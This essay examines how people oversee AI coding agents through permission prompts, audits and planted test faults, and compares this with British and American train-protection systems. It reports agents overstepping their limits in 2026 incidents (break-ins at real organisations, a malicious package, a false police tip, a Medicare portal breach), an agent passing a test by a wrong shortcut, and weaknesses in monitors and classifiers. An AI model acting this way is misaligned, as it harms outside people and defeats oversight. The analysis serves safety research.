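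The classifier's 89% depends heavily on the choice of commands. Anthropic had earlier found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overreaching. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used requests that didn't make clear how much the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of these were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Ambiguous requests may be just as hard for people, so the stress test lowers confidence in the classifier more than it raises confidence in human reviewers.

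The study probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and didn't know the project as its developer would. A developer might notice at once that a command deletes the only copy of something.

Other features of the study probably made people seem better at catching dangerous commands than they would be in real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated. Every session included one dangerous command, which is far more often than serious faults seem to occur in real work, and people miss more when targets are rare. The dangerous command also replaced an unrelated one, so it probably had little to do with what the agent had been doing, whereas in real overreach the command usually looks like a sensible next step.

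The experiment lasted one session, whereas developers answer prompts for months. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and others may not have noticed or admitted it. But a developer who has lost a day's work to an agent may read prompts more closely afterwards, and no participant had such a loss during the experiment.

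Some of these biases make the measured rate too high and others make it too low. Developers working on their own projects could easily catch double 13.6% of dangerous commands, or half of it. Even if they caught triple, they would still miss most of them. The finding that the classifier catches more than people do is also fairly safe for commands as obvious as these, since people would have to catch more than six times as many to match it.

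Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment. The day after the announcement, the developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he accepted its main point, because people do tire of confirming actions. He pointed out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in users' coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence about which mode is safer, because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when changing important live systems, where an agent can do the most damage.

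### Prompts in plain language

In the most similar independent experiment, people were much better at refusing actions, but the conditions were easier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, each described in everyday words. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them.

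One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions. They blocked 60% of the seven unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for the person to decide.

| Action the user had not asked for | Approved by people asked about all 18 actions | Approved by people asked about 10 |
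|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% |

Part of the gap between 60% and 13.6% comes from how common the unrequested actions were. They made up 39% of the total, so people soon had reason to look for them, and 18 decisions are too few to tire anyone. But Yan's first group also seems to have been better at telling the two kinds of action apart. Its d', the signal detection measure of that ability, was about 1.8, compared with about 0.8 for Anthropic's testers if they refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users do. That assumption is rough, and the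 two groups judged very different actions, but plain descriptions probably helped.

The second group had fewer prompts to answer than the first but did no better. This is relevant to escalation because a model had picked out every unrequested action for the second group, and they still approved nearly half of them. However, the prompts didn't include a warning, and some people may have wanted the travel insurance.

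A third group of 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off until the agent was at work decisions they could have settled while they were calm and had time to think. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Overall, this group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, fewer than the people who had no rules.

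Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, and the groups weren't entirely random, because some later recruits went straight into the group with rules. Still, a supervisor who sets every rule to "ask" has to answer the same prompts as before and has no protection beyond those answers.

The 34 people who judged every action took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per decision. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person working at that pace catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would spend about 160 hours answering prompts for every dangerous command they caught.

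### What developers do with prompts at work

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August announcement, compared with the 93% it published earlier. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would approve 99.9% of prompts. The planted command is much better evidence because a perfect reviewer would have refused it.

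Developers' own accounts suggest that many barely read the prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed more than one answer, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

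Reading an approval prompt carefully may not help if it doesn't show what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, reports that most prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line, which gives a reviewer less information than a plan or a preview of file changes. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

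*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives that example in an analysis of 290 incident reports. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files; some reports fall into both groups. The sample includes only incidents, so it can't show how often approval fails.

Many developers approve commands in advance. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also reported that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it isn't clear whether those are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete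 files or send them elsewhere.

In addition, 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that were still shown. Clicking "don't ask again" also turns one decision, possibly made while tired, into permission for every similar command. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

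Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder reported that the share passed 40% by the time users had roughly 750 sessions of experience.

Experienced users also interrupt agents more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. People who stay for 750 sessions are also likely to differ from those who quit after ten. Even experienced users interrupt in only about 9% of turns, which is low if they are supposed to be catching faults as they happen.

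The same study found that 87% of actions on the simplest tasks done through Anthropic's programming interface had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has many more steps, and each one may also be harder to judge.

### What people do judge

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual commands, so users are evidently reading at least some of the plans.

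Users may reject a safe plan because they have thought of something better, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught a fault. Nobody seems to have tested how many people would notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan. But a plan is a good place to notice that an agent has misread what the developer wanted, which was one of the most common faults in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The person only has to compare the plan with what they want, without working out what a command would do.

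Developers also object often once they can see what the agent has done. In the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back on its work after roughly 46%, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. These open-source developers had agreed to publish their sessions, and they may be more critical than most. Even so, the difference suggests that people notice a wrong result much more readily than a wrong step along the way.

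People react most to actions with an obvious risk. Yan's participants usually refused to let the agent post publicly about their travels but nearly always let it phone the airport, though the user had requested neither. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main drive on a Windows computer. When an agent asks to delete something, he asks it why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it himself.

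People may be most useful in judging what the user has agreed to, which is where the classifier is weakest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The user could easily say whether they meant to allow a force-push if asked about it specifically.

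Approving plans also takes less of a supervisor's attention than approving every action. If six agents work in 12-minute runs and each run begins with a plan, the supervisor has 30 plans to review an hour, which leaves 2 minutes for each. At about ten actions per run, the supervisor would have to review 300 actions an hour, with 12 seconds for each.

However, a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. For example, a supervisor might rightly approve a plan to clear the test database, and the agent might then connect to the live one by mistake. If the prompt showed only the plan, the supervisor would have no reason to stop the agent. The prompt would need to name the live database and the number of customer records the agent was about to delete.

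## Checking work after it is done

A supervisor who didn't watch an agent or approve its actions can still read the record after the agent finishes. By then the results are visible, and the agent isn't waiting for an answer. But even a small job can produce a long record. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read. Most supervisors will therefore check only a sample of what their agents do.

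### How many actions to check

Suppose a share p of all actions are faults, and the supervisor checks n actions chosen at random. Then:

chance of seeing no faults = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each piece of work independently has a probability p of containing a fault, the chance of seeing no faults in n pieces is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the supervisor must check enough pieces to bring this down to 5%, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, n is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

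| Rate of faults | Actions to check | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 110,000 | 330,000 | 2,750 hours |

The last row uses the rough rate of visible, hard-to-reverse damage in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues collected. At that rate, finding one such fault by random checks could take more than a year of full-time work.

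The formula also works in reverse. If n randomly chosen actions contain no faults, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n, since a higher rate would nearly always produce at least one. So 300 clean actions suggest a rate below 1 in 100. If the agents take 10,000 actions an hour, that still allows for almost 100 faults an hour.

Random checks are a good way to measure common faults. A supervisor who finds that 12 of 300 actions broke instructions knows the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%, and can check again next month to see whether clearer instructions have helped. But if one action in 10,000 is a disaster, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including one.

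The worst cases can be very rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at real organisations. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six.

Faults also tend to cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may make several in a row. The supervisor will therefore learn more from checking 300 actions spread across 300 sessions than from checking 300 actions in five sessions.

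### Choosing where to look

A supervisor can find more faults by checking the actions most likely to be dangerous than by checking actions at random. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of which are faults. The supervisor singles out 500 risky actions, such as deletions and messages to outsiders, and these include eight of the faults. Checking a random 300 of the 500 would find about five faults on average, while checking a random 300 of all 10,000 would find 0.3.

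In exchange, the supervisor no longer learns how common faults are overall. Five faults in 300 checks is a rate of 1.7% among risky actions, but the overall rate is only 0.1%. The supervisor also learns nothing about the other 9,500 actions. Spending 60 of the 300 checks on a random sample of those would help a little, but even if all 60 were clean, that would only rule out fault rates above 5%, so there could still be up to 475 faults among them.

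Targeted review also depends on guessing where the faults will be. A supervisor who reviews only deletions and payments won't check an agent's web form submissions, and one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false murder tip through a web form.

Large companies can have software scan every record and pass the suspicious ones to people. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A full scan can find much rarer faults than a sample can, but only if the software recognises them. If the software flagged just one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, people would have about 48,000 false alarms to read.

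### Right answers from wrong methods

A supervisor may check the right piece of work and still not recognise the fault in it. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents under set conditions and examine their results and logs afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

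In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers were within the range that the test accepted as correct because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The team discovered the shortcut only when they traced the agent's steps. An audit that looked only at the answer would have passed this work, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for another group of flies.

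For another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, could check this quickly by plotting the positions of the two front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, the data is already wrong.

The plot may not reveal a subtler error. Among the programming languages involved, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but checking it seems closer to auditing a half-finished result.

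The scientists also debated how much to tell an agent before it started. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added details such as intermediate steps and ready-made code for reading the files. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The team worried that a detailed prompt would spoil the test by giving away the solution. A supervisor who just wants the work done doesn't have that worry. Telling the agent to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut, but the supervisor would have to think of that instruction beforehand.

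Passi and Singh describe only one laboratory and don't count how often each practice caught a fault. Still, the case of the flies is a good reason to trace at least some results back through the steps that produced them. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute, because its explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

### Planting faults to test the checker

Airports use threat image projection to measure how often their screeners miss weapons. Software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The weapon exists only on the screen, so missing it harms nobody. Screeners who flag the weapon see a message that it was a test, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it.

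The sampling formulas assume that the checker recognises every fault. Planting known faults among the actions a supervisor audits could test that assumption by measuring the share the supervisor catches. If a supervisor catches 70% of the planted faults and finds no faults in 300 sampled actions, the sample only shows that the fault rate is below 3 / (300 × 0.7), or about 1.4%, instead of 1%.

Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted faults. If a supervisor catches 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If they catch 140 out of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended combining many results before judging a screener, and using a large set of images that represent the real threats.

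Planted faults may also keep people looking, but probably only if they are frequent. The test mammograms that Evans and colleagues planted were too rare for this, so they measured the radiologists' misses without reducing them. Frequent planted faults might work more like the bursts of common targets that helped in laboratory searches. A supervisor who found a planted fault in one of every 50 actions would have a reason to keep looking, even if only one in 10,000 had a real fault, but would probably also flag more harmless actions.

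Showing that this helps with real threats is much harder, because an airport seldom learns about the weapons its screeners miss. Screeners may also come to recognise the test images. A company that writes its own test faults will also tend to plant the kinds it already knows about, so nobody would have planted the fly shortcut without first thinking of it.

### Who noticed, and how late

Several incidents in 2026 show how long faults can go unnoticed, even at organisations that specialise in AI.

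The shortest delay was at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing whether agents could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. They then checked all 122 runs for similar behaviour.

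A random audit of 37 runs, the number given by the 3/p formula, would almost certainly have found at least one of the ten bad ones. But it would have had only a 30% chance of including any particular run, such as the one in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer became suspicious and refused the code. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and it acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

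Anthropic took far longer to deal with the false murder tip. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One of these was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

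Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The police hadn't noticed it either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched their records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

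OpenAI was slow both to notice a breach and to report it. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
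|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But the company waited about four weeks to report a weakness that someone else could have exploited, then sent the report to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency's security team checked daily. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

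All of these agents were running in tests or inside the companies, so the delays may be different for ordinary users. Those users know what they asked for, but a small business can't review billions of runs. The delays also come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered, and there may be others that nobody has found.

### When a later check is too late

The false tip apparently did no harm, because nobody acted on it. If a detective had questioned a suspect because of it in July, a correction in October wouldn't have undone that. A later check helps only if the harm hasn't happened yet or can still be reversed.

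Even a same-day check can come too late. In one of the six runs that Anthropic found in its July review, the agent published a malicious software package on a public site. In the roughly one hour it was online, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The agent also stole passwords or keys from a security company and used them to get further into its systems. A supervisor who read the log that evening could have warned the victims but not prevented the break-in.

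The volunteer who refused the malicious code in AISI's tests was also checking finished work, but the code hadn't taken effect yet because the project held each proposed change until a person accepted it. Supervisors can often arrange a similar delay, for example by having agents draft emails without sending them or put new code on a separate branch. This gives supervisors more time to check the work, but it also adds to their backlog.

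Holding work back is less useful against an agent that finds a way around the hold. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its own tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

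## How railways moved from warning drivers to stopping trains

Railways guarded against signallers' mistakes long before they guarded against drivers' mistakes. Interlocks in the signal box prevented signallers from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. On most main lines, no similar device stopped a train when its driver missed a red signal, and for decades Britain relied on a warning horn in the cab. Equipment that brakes the train became standard only after several fatal crashes.

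Part of the reason is that drivers seldom make this mistake. In 2014 British trains passed a red signal about once every 1.2 million miles, or 291 times in the year, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). But a few such errors end in disaster. Andrew Evans's *The economics of railway safety* (2013) lists 167 fatal collisions and derailments with a known cause in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. In about half of them, a train had passed a red signal (61) or was going too fast (23).

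### A horn the driver can cancel

British Rail installed the Automatic Warning System, or AWS, between the 1950s and the 1980s. Shortly before a signal, the train runs over magnets between the rails. If the signal is green, a bell rings in the cab. If it is at caution or red, a horn sounds, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button within a couple of seconds.

Once the driver has pressed the button to cancel the horn, AWS doesn't check whether the train slows down, so the driver can still pass the red signal at full speed. Chris Dyer explains in *The future for UK train protection systems* that the industry therefore doesn't count AWS as a protection system.

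The horn also sounds the same at caution as at red. A driver following another train on a busy line may meet one caution signal after another and correctly cancel the horn each time. When the next signal is red, the driver may cancel the horn out of habit, much as the Italian drivers kept a finger on their alerter buttons.

In 1997 an express train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The driver hadn't responded to the caution signals before the red one. No horn reminded him, because the Automatic Warning System (AWS) was switched off. Staff had reported a fault in it that nobody had fixed. The public inquiry found that running trains with AWS off was not uncommon, and that the operator, Great Western, had almost ten AWS faults a week.

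The express also carried a much better system, automatic train protection (ATP), as part of a trial. ATP would have prevented the crash, but it wasn't in use.

### Calculating when to brake

ATP compares a train's speed with the speed from which it can still stop in time. The distance a train needs is:

distance = v × delay + v² / (2 × deceleration)

Here v is the speed in metres per second and the delay is the time before the brakes take effect. A train at 160 km/h (100 mph) covers 44.4 metres a second. If it slows by 0.9 metres per second every second, it needs 44.4² / 1.8, or about 1,100 metres, to stop without any delay. A 5-second delay adds 220 metres.

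Drivers often can't see a signal from a full stopping distance away, so a caution signal comes first. A driver who misses the caution and brakes only on seeing the red may be too late to stop before it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 200 km/h the train needs about 1,700 metres to stop, over 50% more than at 160 km/h.

The same formula gives the highest speed from which a train can stop in the distance it has left.

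| Distance left before the red signal | Highest safe speed if the brakes act at once | Highest safe speed with a 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 153 km/h | 143 km/h |
| 500 metres | 108 km/h | 99 km/h |
| 250 metres | 76 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 100 metres | 48 km/h | 40 km/h |

These speeds, plotted against distance, form a curve that falls to zero at the signal. An ATP computer on the train calculates the curve from information sent by the track and keeps checking the train's speed against it. A train doing 120 km/h is safe 1,000 metres from the signal but much too fast at 500 metres. If the driver hasn't slowed enough by then, the computer applies the brakes, no matter how many warnings the driver has acknowledged.

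In the late 1980s, British Rail intended to install ATP across its whole network. By 1994, two pilot projects, on Great Western and Chiltern trains, had shown that it worked but was poor value for money. The government dropped the national plan in March 1995, on condition that the railways develop something less comprehensive to deal with drivers' errors.

### A speed trap before the signal

The cheaper replacement was the Train Protection and Warning System, or TPWS. It uses pairs of radio loops on the track to check trains at one or two places instead of continuously.

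The first pair is a speed trap some distance before the signal. When the train crosses the first loop, an onboard timer starts. If the signal is red and the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. For example, if the loops were 30 metres apart and the timer ran for one second, the trap would brake any train going faster than 30 metres a second, or about 67 mph. The second pair is at the signal and brakes any train that passes it at red, however slowly.

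A train that starts braking only at the signal needs room to stop beyond it. British signals normally have a safety margin, called the overlap, between the signal and the point where a train could hit another, and its standard length is 200 yards. TPWS assumes that trains can brake at 12% of gravity, or about 1.2 m/s², so a train that starts braking at the signal can stop within 200 yards from at most 46 mph. The speed trap starts the braking earlier, which raises the limit for basic TPWS to 74 mph.

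Faster trains slow down but don't stop in time. By the same formula, a train that sets off the trap at 125 mph would still be doing about 100 mph at the end of the overlap. According to Dyer, about a third of British rail mileage had a speed limit above 75 mph, and many trains couldn't brake at the assumed rate.

The government made TPWS compulsory in the summer of 1999. On 5 October, before the railways had installed it, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside London's Paddington station, and hit an express almost head-on. Both drivers and 29 passengers died.

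Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised how Thames Trains, the commuter train's operator, had trained its driver, who had joined the industry only that February. But Cullen thought the company's 1998 decision not to fit ATP had been reasonable, Railway Gazette reported. Drivers had already passed the same signal at red eight times in just over five years, according to Thompsons Solicitors. So many errors at one signal suggest a problem with the signal as well as the drivers.

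Cullen and John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, then held a joint inquiry into train protection as a whole. They concluded that TPWS would have prevented Ladbroke Grove but not Southall. They had considerable doubts about how effective TPWS would be, but recommended installing it because cancelling it wouldn't bring full protection any sooner.

The railways finished the work in 2003. They had planned to equip about 20% of signals, chosen for their risk, but under public pressure they equipped about 13,000, or 42%. Most of these protect junctions, where a train that passes a red signal is most likely to collide with another train.

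### How much safer Britain became

The rail industry expected TPWS to remove more than 80% of the risk that full ATP would prevent, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). Uff and Cullen expected it to make deaths from passed red signals about two-thirds less likely. RSSB, the industry's safety body, now gives a figure closer to theirs. Its *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) credits TPWS with a 60% cut in the risk from passed red signals, speeding and collisions with the buffers at the end of the line.

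The accident record also improved. Evans found that no fatal accidents of the kind ATP prevents occurred between the installation of TPWS and early 2012. A later analysis, *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020), reports no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns of any kind from 2008 to 2019. Together, the two analyses show no fatal crashes caused by passing a red signal in the 16 years from 2004 to 2019.

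Before TPWS, such crashes happened a little less than once every two years. If they had continued at one every three years, the chance of 16 years in a row without one would have been only about 0.5%. So the risk almost certainly fell, but TPWS wasn't the only cause. Fatal train accidents per kilometre had been falling by about 5.5% a year since 1967, which would halve them every 13 years without any new equipment. If the rate of these crashes had already dropped to one every six years, the chance of 16 years without one would have been 7%.

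The Train Protection Strategy Group attributes the steep drop in risk between 2003 and 2008 to an industry-wide effort to stop drivers passing red signals in the first place, to TPWS, and to the withdrawal of old Mark 1 carriages, which gave passengers less protection in a collision. The same regulations required both TPWS and the withdrawal of the carriages, which makes their effects hard to separate.

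Trains also pass red signals less often than they used to. The annual number fell from 771 in 1994/95 to 596 in 1999/2000, before TPWS, and was 288 in 2023/24. TPWS usually acts too late to keep a train from passing the signal, so most of this fall probably came from better training and signalling. Progress has stalled since 2012, when the annual total reached its low of 238. TPWS made the remaining mistakes less dangerous by stopping most trains before they could hit anything.

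### Positive Train Control

The American version of ATP is Positive Train Control (PTC). Regulators considered it for years and rejected it as poor value for money. Then, on 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB concluded that the driver had missed the signal because he was sending text messages. It also blamed the lack of PTC, which would have stopped the train before the signal.

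Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks. The law required PTC on main lines used by passenger trains or by certain freight trains carrying toxic gases. A PTC system has to prevent four things:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by speeding
- trains entering a stretch of track where people are working
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position

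Another crash that influenced Congress happened in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, when a switch in the wrong position sent a freight train off the main line and into a parked train, killing nine people. British TPWS wouldn't necessarily stop a train in that situation, because it responds to red signals and to excessive speed at fixed points.

The original deadline was the end of 2015. The railroads had to equip thousands of locomotives, and each company's locomotives had to work with the equipment on other companies' tracks. Shortly before the deadline, Congress postponed it to the end of 2018, with extensions available to 2020. The railroads finished in December 2020, 12 years after the law passed.

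The NTSB's *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014) describes a crash at Spuyten Duyvil in New York early on 1 December 2013. A commuter train entered a 30 mph curve at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people and injuring at least 61. The driver had fallen asleep and never braked. He had undiagnosed severe sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder that disrupts sleep. Less than two weeks earlier, he had switched from late shifts to ones that began before dawn.

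The NTSB named the missing PTC as a contributing cause. To slow a train for a curve, the computer uses the same calculation as for a red signal, except that the train doesn't have to stop:

distance = (starting speed² − permitted speed²) / (2 × deceleration)

Slowing from 82 to 30 mph at 0.9 m/s² takes about 650 metres. The train had been doing 70 mph or more for much of the 2.5 miles before the curve, so PTC would have had plenty of time to slow it without having to detect that the driver was asleep.

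### What it costs to save a life

Evans collected official and independent estimates for the three systems. The last row divides each system's cost by the number of deaths it should prevent, counting injuries as fractions of a death.

| | British ATP | TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
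| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
| Safety benefit for each pound or dollar spent | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Official value of preventing one death | £0.78 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Cost for each death prevented | £15 million | £12 million | $168 million |

None of the three comes close to paying for itself through safety. The government rejected ATP, but two of the systems went ahead.

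The estimates are poor evidence that TPWS cost less than ATP for each death prevented, though TPWS was probably quicker to install. The ATP estimate discounts future benefits by 8% a year, so a death prevented in ten years' time counts as less than half of one prevented today. The TPWS estimate doesn't discount at all. Without discounting, ATP might have cost about £7 million for each death prevented, assuming that most of the money was spent at the start. However, Evans thinks in hindsight that the £482 million was too low.

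Placing a higher value on a life would not change the conclusion. Britain's safety regulator used £2.65 million per death prevented when it assessed TPWS, according to another answer in Hansard (2002). That is more than double the figure Evans used, but it would raise the safety benefits of TPWS only to about 30% of its cost.

British law partly explains why railways spend so much more than this. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a 1949 court ruling lets them refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Evans argues that this test made sense when the only monetary figure for a death was the compensation paid to the family. In the 1949 case, a coal miner's widow had received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 money. The official value of preventing a death in 2009 was about 60 times that, but the wording of the test hasn't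 changed.

Public reaction also matters. Uff and Cullen accepted that any future automatic train protection (ATP) system would cost many times more than cost-benefit analysis could justify, but they thought this analysis shouldn't be the only criterion, and they found a general consensus in favour of ATP. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration wrote that "Congress has in effect set its own value on PTC" (positive train control).

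The objection to this safety equipment is that the money could save more people elsewhere. Collisions and derailments caused only about 8% of accidental deaths on British railways in the 2000s, excluding trespassers, and about 3% in the United States. Accidents at level crossings, where roads cross the track, caused 39% in Britain and 89% in the United States. Passengers might also switch to cars, which are more dangerous, if the equipment raised fares, though Evans and a colleague found that this effect would be small.

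A partial system that works also weakens the case for a full one. Uff and Cullen saw TPWS as a stopgap until the European Train Control System (ETCS), a modern form of ATP, could replace it. They wanted full protection by 2008 on routes with trains faster than 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. But the Train Protection Strategy Group estimated that the accidents TPWS might still fail to prevent cause the equivalent of only 0.66 deaths a year. It would be reasonable to spend about £2.4 million a year to eliminate them.

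A minister told the House of Lords that a national system using ETCS would cost an estimated £3.7 billion over 40 years, or more than £90 million a year (Hansard, 2003). Only £347 million of the expected £7.5 billion in benefits came from safety, and the rest came from other improvements, such as running more trains on the same track. RSSB now expects the change from TPWS to ETCS to take at least 30 years.

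### When protection fails

Train protection can fail because somebody has turned it off, as at Southall, or because of a fault that nobody knows about. A carefully designed AWS or ATP system stops the train if it loses contact with its equipment. TPWS doesn't always do this, and a fault can leave the driver unaware that it won't brake the train.

The Train Protection Strategy Group's risk estimates assume that TPWS fails 2% of the times it is needed. That includes broken equipment, trains running with TPWS wrongly switched off, and drivers who override it. The equipment is available about 99.98% of the time, so most of the 2% is probably an allowance for what people do. The two figures come from different studies, and neither is a count of actual failures in emergencies.

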